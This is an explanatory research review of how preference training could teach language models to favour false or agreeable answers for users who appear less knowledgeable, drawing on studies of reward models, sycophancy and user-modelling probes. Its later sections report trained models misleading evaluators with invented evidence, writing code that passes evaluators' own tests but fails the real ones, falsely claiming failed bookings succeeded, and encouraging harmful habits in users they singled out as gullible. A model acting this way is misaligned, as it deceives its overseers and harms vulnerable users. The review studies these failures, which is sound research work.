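| Looks like a novice (80% reliable) | 46% | −0.16 | 63% |

With the perfect cue, the average over both groups is 70% both before and after training. A test that averaged over users would therefore show no change, while a test written entirely in expert prose would show a large improvement. The imperfect cue does less harm, lowering the rate from 70% to 63% for people who look like novices, including experts who type carelessly. On those prompts, the false answer would become more likely than the true one only at an optimisation strength above about 5.3.

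### When somebody else judges the answers

Independent labelling removes the dependence on who is asking because the prompt no longer carries information about the rater. If each prompt goes to a rater drawn at random from the same population, the true answer wins 62.5% of comparisons on both the misspelled and the medical versions of the question. The reward gap is +0.51 on both, and a reward model that took spelling into account would fit the labels worse. This protects novices only while enough raters know the facts. If more than about 73% were novices, the myth would win most comparisons on every prompt, including the experts'. Author-coupled labelling with a perfect cue would then make the true answer win again on experts' prompts but leave novices no better off.

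In OpenAI's early preference training, the people who ranked the answers mostly hadn't written the prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts used to train the reward model and contractors wrote 6,623. A team of about 40 contractors ranked the answers. The paper acknowledges that labellers might misjudge what the user wanted, since they had only the prompt to go on.

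The link can return if raters try to judge on the user's behalf. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt and, when labelling training data, to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness, although it reversed that order for its final evaluations. To collect overall quality scores, Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to rate how happy they would be with each answer. A rater who follows that instruction on a misspelled question may picture someone who wants familiar, practical advice.

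In the worked example, about 45% of the judgements on novice-looking prompts would have to follow a novice's preferences before the gap fell below zero. That seems a lot to expect. Raters are asked to imagine sending the prompt, not to forget what they know, and a rater who knows that the arthritis claim is a myth has little reason to choose it because the prompt contains a spelling mistake. A smaller effect is more plausible. If 20% of judgements followed the imagined novice's preferences, the gap on those prompts would shrink from +0.51 to +0.28, which would still favour the true answer.

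This dependence can also arise without role-playing. A developer may send technical-looking prompts to specialists, because only a specialist can judge a technical answer, and send the rest to general raters. The prompt's vocabulary then predicts the rater's knowledge, even though neither group wrote the prompts. With the numbers above, the medical version of the question would have a gap of +2.20. The gap on the misspelled version would depend on the general raters, and could be negative if most of them were novices.

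### What the reward model does with knowledge it cannot see

When prompts reveal nothing about the rater, the reward model has to combine the judgements of people who know different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's knowledge is hidden context unless the prompt reveals it. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them, and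 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method relying on comparisons alone can always recover the average benefit.

They also prove that standard training instead produces a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the alternatives. This assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. With two answers, the ranking is decided by majority vote, which is why the true answer won in the example when there was no cue.

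When raters compare three answers, a reward model can score the truth below the myth even though most raters prefer the truth. Suppose the third answer is an exaggerated warning that cracking your knuckles will cripple your hands within a year. 62.5% of raters rank the truth first, the myth second and the exaggeration last. The other 37.5% believe the myth, so they rank it first, the exaggeration second and the truth last. The truth then beats each of the other answers 62.5% of the time. The myth beats the truth only 37.5% of the time but always beats the exaggeration, for an average of 68.75%. The fitted reward model therefore scores the myth about 0.19 points above the truth. So a reward model that cannot distinguish between users may still favor the myth for everyone, depending on which other answers the raters compared.

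Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number, and a wide range indicates that something not recorded in the data divides the raters. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters labelled one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the prompt and answer explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels. When the researchers combined the two parts without marking which labels came from which, the figure fell to 53%.

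The hidden factor in that test was the labelling goal, not the raters' knowledge, but the same method might flag questions on which experts and novices disagree. It wouldn't show which side was right, because a wide range of scores would look the same whether the question involved a medical myth or a matter of taste.

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

The most developed theory of how a reward gap changes a policy concerns sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. Let *g* equal 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief, and 0 for an answer that does not. For the policy that exactly maximises the training objective, they prove that

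$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs on a given prompt. The covariance on the right is positive when the starting model's high-reward answers show the behaviour more often than its other answers do. Optimisation therefore amplifies any behaviour that is over-represented among the answers the reward model scores highly.

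The theorem holds for any behaviour, so *g* can also mark the false answer about knuckles. For a user who is certainly a novice, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.29) ÷ 0.50, or about 0.30, so false answers rise from 30% to 60%, as in the table. The product of the starting model's two probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.7, is largest when that model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain. If the starting model gave the true answer 99% of the time, the same negative gap would lower that only to about 97%. A biased reward therefore does much less harm to a model that already states the facts reliably.

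Under light optimisation, the behaviour grows if the answers that show it have a higher average reward than the answers that do not. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. One kind of answer can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward, because differences in Bradley-Terry reward are log-odds, so a few answers that almost always lose can lower the average a lot. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is about 0.09 below the correction's. Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because the best few answers of each kind then matter more than the average.

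A preference for agreement could come from raters liking answers that seem supportive, whatever they themselves believe, or from raters favouring answers that match their own beliefs. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who holds the misconception both writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling. They do not test this. A test would require two reward models trained on the same prompts and answers, one with labels from the people who wrote the prompts and the other with labels from strangers.

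The conjecture relies on the same mechanism as the worked example, but with a stronger cue. A user who writes "I think the answer is yes" has almost told the reader which answer they would pick. A spelling mistake is much weaker evidence, because it only raises the chance that the writer holds the misconception. Author-coupled labelling could therefore produce a reward model that strongly favours agreement with stated beliefs and depends only slightly on signs of competence.

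### How often public reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the mean reward gap on questions with known answers, drawn from tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. To add pressure, they had the user either tentatively suggest an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, or challenge the model's first answer and ask if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

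The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The rates were similar across the three reward models and sources of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model directly. Some of the measured gap may come from style, because an instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

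The mean gap did predict what optimisation would do. The researchers sorted prompts by the sign of the gap, using answers from one model, and then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, the share of sycophantic answers rose as the number of attempts grew. On the other prompts it fell. This matters for the hypothesis about competence, because it suggests that measuring reward gaps is a reasonable way to find out which behaviours training will strengthen. (The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would stop the increase.)

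All these prompts varied what the user believed, not how much the user seemed to know. The figure of 30 to 40% shows that reward models often prefer the wrong answer when a few words from the user name that answer or reject the right one. It is not an estimate of how often they favour false answers for users who seem uninformed.

### Reward models that receive the user as an input

Some developers want scores to depend on the user. A personalised reward model takes the prompt, the answer and information about the user, such as their past questions or choices. This would help in the Pell Grant example, where a model given a student's family income could favour advice about the grant only for students who need it.

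The same design could cause the harm in the worked example even when it works as intended. Given a record of a novice's preferences, an accurate personalised model would assign the true answer about knuckles a gap of −0.62, because the novice would choose the false one. A student's income changes which advice is useful to them, but a user's knowledge of anatomy doesn't change whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. A model fitted only to choices cannot distinguish the two cases.

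Current personalised reward models may not be accurate enough for this to matter much. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one follows a particular user's stated wishes and the other deliberately ignores them. The best reward model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. It did this without seeing any profile, probably because personal wishes overlap with general quality. Models built for personalisation stayed below 68% in every area. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because several are designed for more than the one question per user that the dataset provides.

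Simply adding a user's profile to the input of a standard reward model made its judgements worse. The benchmark also doesn't test cases where truth and preference conflict. Ma and colleagues had people check the facts in both answers, and even the rejected answers scored at least 4.55 out of 5 for accuracy. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test and still reward an answer that endorses a myth the user believes.

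### Testing the gap directly

The hypothesis implies a simple experiment on any reward model. Fix a question and a pair of answers, one true and one false. Write several versions of the prompt that differ only in how much the user seems to know, and score both answers under each. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap,

$$D = \Delta(x_{\text{expert}}) - \Delta(x_{\text{novice}}).$$

In the worked example, *D* is 2.8 with a perfect cue, about 1.5 with the 80% cue, and zero under fully independent labelling. Comparing gaps instead of scores removes constant shifts between prompts, which do not affect training. A positive *D* means the true answer's lead over the false one is smaller when the user looks like a novice. Training favours the false answer only if the novice's gap is below zero.

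The test also needs to control for style. A good reward model may score plain language higher when the user writes plainly, so if the false answer is plainer than the true one, its score will rise because of its style. Writing each answer in both a plain and a technical version, and comparing true and false answers only within the same version, would separate the effect of style from that of accuracy.

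No published study appears to have run this test on a public reward model with cues to the user's competence. The closest is *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of a person mentioned, on topics such as cooking where this should make no difference. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a public reward model from the Skywork family scored each answer with both versions of the prompt.

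Identical answers scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black person, and about 0.24 points higher for a man than for a woman. Most of this was a constant shift, which doesn't affect training. But the increase also depended on which prompt the answer had been written for. Changing the prompt from the black version to the white version added 0.33 points to answers written for the white version and 0.15 to answers written for the black version. The difference of 0.18 is the equivalent of *D* for race, and the equivalent for gender was 0.29.

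Differences of this size could reverse a preference only where the gap was already small. With the gender figure, for instance, a gap that averaged +0.51 over the two prompts would be about +0.37 on one and +0.66 on the other. The answers also came from a starting model trained to be indifferent to demographics, so they probably contained little that would change the reward model's scores. Even so, training against this reward model widened the differences between the answers to the two groups. Demir and colleagues did not compare true answers with false ones, and race and gender are not evidence of how much a person knows.

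Other studies report more striking results but don't measure the quantity that matters here. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*) used reward models to score the same GPT-4o answers to 127 questions, with no user profile and with each of six psychological profiles. For a distressed, unconfident user, one reward model raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations and another lowered them by 1.12. They conclude that training with the first model would prioritise vulnerable users and training with the second would neglect them.

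The experiment used only one answer to each question, so it cannot distinguish a change in preference between answers from a constant shift in scores. The second model also lowered its scores by 1.02 standard deviations for a driven, assertive user, which suggests that it reacted mainly to the presence of a profile.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) comes closer in method because it measures how confidently a reward model prefers the better answer after controlled changes to the prompt. On ordinary chat questions, four of five kinds of change significantly affected a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, while none significantly affected a larger Skywork model. The wording of a prompt can therefore change this confidence in some public models, but the changes were meant to test robustness, not to suggest how knowledgeable the user was.

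Research on dialect supports the same conclusion. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that most reward models responded to dialect, but the direction of the effect changed from task to task. Dialect is not a sign of ignorance, and an effect that changes direction between tasks looks more like noise in the training data than a learned estimate of what the user knows.

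Reward models can learn to respond strongly to short phrases. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on votes from an online legal advice forum. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. However, the phrase was part of the answer, which is the text a reward model is trained to judge. In the test proposed here, the cue would appear only in the prompt.

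The result would also depend on which reward model is tested. The worked example predicts a *D* near zero for a model trained on independent labels, and finding this would reveal little about a model trained on votes from people judging answers to their own questions. A convincing test would include both kinds of model.

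## How models infer a user's competence

Researchers have mostly tested whether chat models, not reward models, can detect a user's competence. Their findings still matter here because a reward model usually starts out as a chat model.

### Probes and steering vectors

As a language model reads, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the user went to college. Researchers fit the weights on conversations where they know the user's education, then test the probe on new ones. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the user's education. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes, or that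 it has inferred anything beyond what is already evident from the words in the conversation.

A steering vector is a way to test influence. Researchers add it to the activations while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the vector and α sets the strength. If adding *v* makes the answers more technical, then *v* can influence how technical they are. Whether the model's own activations move along *v* in normal use is a separate matter. The vector may also not stand for the concept it is named after. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically very different vectors changed a model's behaviour in the same way. The effects also vary from prompt to prompt. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering that works on average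 can do nothing on some prompts or push the answer the wrong way, and strong steering can degrade the text.

### Reading education from a conversation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used both tools on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with the user's education, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 4,500 in which the user had some schooling, a high school education, or at least a college education. They added an unfinished sentence about the user's education to the end of each conversation and trained probes on the activations at its last word. The best probe was 96% accurate on conversations held back from training.

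To steer the model, they trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message and used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They then had the model answer 30 questions twice, steering it once towards a user with a college education and once towards a user with some schooling. GPT-4 correctly matched all 30 pairs of answers to the two kinds of user. It could have done so from vocabulary alone, but in one example the facts changed too. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

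Chen and colleagues took the probes as evidence that the model has an internal "user model". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of the probes' accuracy the text alone could explain. A classifier given only short runs of text from the conversations, without the activations, predicted the user's education, age, gender and socioeconomic status with 92% to 98% accuracy. The probes reached 94% to 98%, each within the text classifier's margin of error. Chen and colleagues had argued that rising accuracy in deeper layers showed the probes did more than read the raw text, but even in the best layers the probes did not clearly outperform the text classifier. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

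The conversations may also have been unusually easy to classify. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the patterns it used were specific to the model playing the user. GPT-4, which had no labelled examples, couldn't determine a user's education from these conversations unless somebody stated it.

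The hypothesis about reward models can still hold despite this criticism, because a reward model can link certain wording to raters' choices without an internal model of the user. But the criticism removes the evidence that models estimate competence separately from the words that suggest it.

### The expertise vector

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of competence itself in three small open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote one set of sentences in the voice of experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in the voice of beginners ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). None of the sentences named an occupation. They averaged the model's activations over each set and subtracted the beginners' average from the experts' to get an expertise vector. To score a new prompt,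 they measured how far the activations at its last token lie along this vector.

GPT-5 then wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, and Fuentes and Mueller added a sentence about the user to each question. For nearly all occupations, the score was higher when the user claimed the job the question was about than when they claimed an unrelated one. All three models also gave higher scores to adults than to children, and all but Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to college graduates than to people who had never attended college. Some shifts had nothing to do with competence. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users who described themselves as low-income.

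Adding the vector to the activations raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the reading level. The researchers measured reading level by averaging two standard formulas. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling that a text requires:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

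The other, the Dale-Chall score, combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list that fourth-graders know.

Neither reading-level formula accounts for truth. "Knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.4, while "Knuckle cracking causes arthritis" has a grade of 12.5, because the false sentence has fewer short words. A model that gave novices the same facts in plainer words would produce the result that Fuentes and Mueller found, and so would a model that gave them plainly worded myths.

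A second experiment suggests that the vector affects more than style. The researchers gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and asked whether to hire each candidate. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of them without steering, 74.6% with the vector added and 24.8% with it subtracted. For Llama-3-8B, subtracting the vector cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet in the unsteered Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The vector could change that model's decisions, but without steering the model apparently based them on something else.

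### Guesses from ordinary conversations

Real users rarely say that they have studied a topic for years. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, none with planted cues. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about each user, such as whether the person went to school or university and whether their reasoning was simple, moderate or sophisticated. They treated each model's answers as its beliefs about the user, whether or not the answers were correct.

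They then tried to compress those beliefs into 128 numbers. One copy of the model processes the conversation, and a trained map reduces its activations to the 128 numbers. A second map inserts these into another copy, which receives only the question about the user. In the self-distillation that the title refers to, training adjusts both maps until the second copy gives the same answers as a model that received the conversation.

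In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers switched 78% of the model's guesses to the intended answer, averaged over 13 attributes, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the original activations and 13% for random vectors. The edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Beyond the multiple-choice answers, changing the user's apparent intent from hostile to harmless lowered the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Holmov and colleagues didn't test whether editing education or reasoning ability changes the accuracy of an answer.

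They also found that results from planted cues may not carry over to ordinary use. They trained probes on prompts with an explicit cue about the user, following the approach of Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) in *Reading Between the Prompts*. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar prompts, but 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without planted cues. Part of the drop may be because the first test compares the probe with the planted cue and the second compares it with the model's own guess. The drop is still a reason for caution about the expertise vector, which Fuentes and Mueller built entirely from explicit statements.

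Some evidence also comes from much larger models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, trained at Anthropic, that translates activations into written descriptions. These descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Some of the details are made up, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

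In one case, researchers traced a model's inference about users to its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the writer for a non-native speaker on flimsy evidence. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, so guessing the writer's first language helped to predict the answer. The mistake was in example answers rather than preference labels, but it shows that a large model can learn to look for faint signs of who is writing when the training data makes them useful.

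A model's written reasoning may not reveal such inferences. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the names and backgrounds of different users. The models became slightly less confident about their own behaviour when the user was a well-known AI researcher, but their reasoning mentioned the user in under 1% of trials. Telling the models that the user's job was to test AI models for misbehaviour had a similar effect on confidence, though their reasoning mentioned the job far more often. The pilot found no effect on several tasks with more clear-cut answers.

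### How reliable the guesses are

A person's expertise can vary from one question to the next. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, asked GPT-4o to judge a user's expertise from a single question, five times per question, choosing from five levels or "unknown". On questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, agreement between the runs was only 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, and GPT-4o chose "unknown" 28% of the time. On a set of school science questions, it chose "unknown" 83% of the time.

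When the researchers assigned each simulated user a competence level, GPT-4o identified it from the question alone in 16% to 20% of cases, no better than guessing among five levels. This was almost inevitable, because the questions came from existing tests, not from the users. A real user's spelling and phrasing would reveal more about their competence. When the model could question the user before judging, it asked about one question on average, and its accuracy rose to between 77% and 87%. With human participants playing an assigned level, accuracy was 69% to 77%.

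Models do better with real questions and some of the user's history. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) collected 1,270 questions from 40 students, who rated their own expertise on each one from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 estimated the rating for a new question from ten of the same student's earlier questions and their ratings. Its average error was 0.49 points from the text alone and 0.40 when it also had data on typing speed and pauses. The best earlier method was off by 1.16, which is worse than always guessing "novice". About half the ratings were 1, so that guess would have given an average error of about 0.95. GPT-4.1's estimates were worse when the ten examples came from other students.

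Guesses this noisy weaken the hypothesis. In the worked example with experts and novices, suppose only 60% of people who look like novices are novices, well short of the 73% or so at which the reward gap changes sign. The true answer then wins 57% of comparisons on novice-looking prompts and keeps a reward gap of +0.28. If the cue is equally unreliable for experts, the gap for people who look like experts is +0.75. With the same starting model and optimisation strength as before, training raises the share of true answers from 70% to 80% for people who look like novices and to 91% for people who look like experts.

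Repeated judgements by GPT-4o vary partly because the model samples its answers at random. A reward model normally gives the same prompt the same score, so it doesn't have this source of noise, but a short question still contains little evidence of the user's competence. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for long conversations, stated occupations and stored profiles than for a single typed question.

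### Approval for answers that fit the user

Preference training could teach a model to estimate competence even if no rater ever preferred a false answer. In the main experiment by Park, Tark and Gong, each student saw two answers to every question, both from a version of GPT-4o. One was an ordinary answer, and the other was written to match the student's self-rated expertise in its detail, terminology and complexity. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the matched ones. Sixteen of the students later rated new answers to their old questions. Ordinary answers averaged 3.59, answers matched to the model's estimate of their expertise 3.98, and answers matched to their own rating 4.01. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

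This was author-coupled labelling. A reward model trained on such ratings would predict them better if it estimated the user's expertise. It could learn to do this from cases where experts and novices prefer honest answers in different forms, and could then also use the estimate on questions where they disagree about the facts.

The evidence for this preference is limited. The participants were students with an average age of 23, and only 25 of the follow-up questions came from self-rated experts. Neither experiment included answers deliberately fitted to the wrong level, so some of the gain may come from the extra instructions rather than from matching the user's level.

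Data from a deployed chatbot point partly the other way. In *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo rated the expertise shown in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, classing 64% of users as novices but 77% of the chatbot's answers as proficient or expert. In 57% of conversations the answers showed more expertise than the user did, and in 4% they showed less. Estimated satisfaction was generally higher with expert-level answers whatever the user's level, so training a reward model on satisfaction would do little to make it distinguish between users. These are correlations, however, and a language model estimated the satisfaction scores. Users also wrote more when the chatbot answered at their level, so training on engagement instead of satisfaction would reward matching the user's level.

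## What models learn when they are trained on fallible feedback

A model's accurate guess about the user does harm only if training rewards the model for acting on it. Two experiments from 2024 trained language models on feedback that could reward bad answers, then examined what the models had learned. In one experiment, the prompt gave no information about who would judge the answer, while in the other it described the judge.

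### Raters the model cannot see

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks for which they knew the correct answers. One was reading comprehension, where the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The other was programming. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, about 34 on average. (A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output.)

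The training rewards approximated the judgement of people with limited time or information. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on 38,716 Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, the researchers found that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 if it didn't. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

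Real people then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the model before and after training. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew which version had written an answer, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

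| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

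The answers won more approval but were barely more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how much more convincing the wrong answers became. With the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The evaluators had not become careless, since the readers used the full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

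The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but afterward its inventions were more persuasive and it no longer slipped into arguing for the other answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the real ones.

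As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models again but rewarded them for true correctness. This time correctness improved, and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. These results support the view that the models learned to persuade from the flawed rewards.

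The study provides little evidence about the effect of evaluators' knowledge, though. Wen and colleagues note that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators. In the reading task, the evaluators were limited more by time than by knowledge, and a doctor is no better than anyone else at judging a claim about an unfamiliar story.

### A dispute over the reward

Other researchers doubt that ordinary training would produce these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. They were given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The policy received only around the first 482 tokens of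 the passage, while the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these excerpts were too short to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched the policy to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly, but its drop in accuracy also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

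An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people in a hurry cannot check a long article either, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Their figures give some support to the comparison with hurried people, since even before the model's training, readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, not much better than guessing. But a hurried reader can still look up a suspicious quotation, which a reward model cannot do without the passage. The original paper also presented its training as standard and did not mention the missing passages.

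The critique weakens the programming result less than the reading result. Chandna and colleagues found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. However, they did not rerun this task, and in the earlier version they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study for either task. The programming experiment is therefore the better evidence that a model can learn to get past the checks people actually make. The reading experiment mostly shows what happens when the reward contains no information about the truth.

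### Users the model can see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at author-coupled feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of a chatbot's own users. (Carroll is also one of the authors of the critique above.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for simulated users in four settings. The users discussed problems such as smoking or gambling with a chatbot therapist, tried to book a ticket through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. Another language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

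Training ran in rounds:

1. The chatbot talked to a fresh batch of simulated users, who rated its replies.
2. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up votes and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down votes.
3. An algorithm called KTO made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. KTO learns from single votes instead of comparisons and needs no separate reward model.
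4. The updated chatbot went into the next round, until the ratings stopped improving.

The starting chatbot, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and almost never behaved badly in most of these settings. When every user rewarded harmful replies, it began behaving badly within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged people to drink, steal or gamble. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk people out of the trip so the failure wouldn't come up. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

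Many people would reject a therapist who told them to keep gambling, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their bad habits, and the other rewarded it for sensible advice. Each prompt included a profile of the user, like one a chatbot with a memory feature might have, with a name, age, job, history and character traits. The first group's traits suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the second group's suggested independence.

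Even when only 2% of users belonged to the gullible group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could single them out because it could predict from a user's profile when a harmful reply would be rewarded.

### How clear the signal has to be

The word "gullible" could itself have prompted some of the harmful behaviour, since a language model has read plenty about how to take advantage of gullible people. Williams and colleagues tested this with four other versions of the profiles, in which half the users rewarded harmful replies. In one version, the profiles differed only in whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue. Only users who liked red rewarded harmful replies, and the chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that describing someone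 as gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

A person's favourite colour is unrelated to their judgement, so the model must have learned how it predicted approval from the ratings alone. Competence cues such as spelling mistakes or technical vocabulary could work in the same way if they predicted approval as reliably.

The other versions gave the chatbot weaker signals about the user. In one, with no profile and only subtle differences in the users' messages, the chatbot had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but not after two. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could distinguish users only by the rest of the conversation. Its targeting was less accurate in this version, with harmful behavior in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded it and 20% of conversations with those who didn't.

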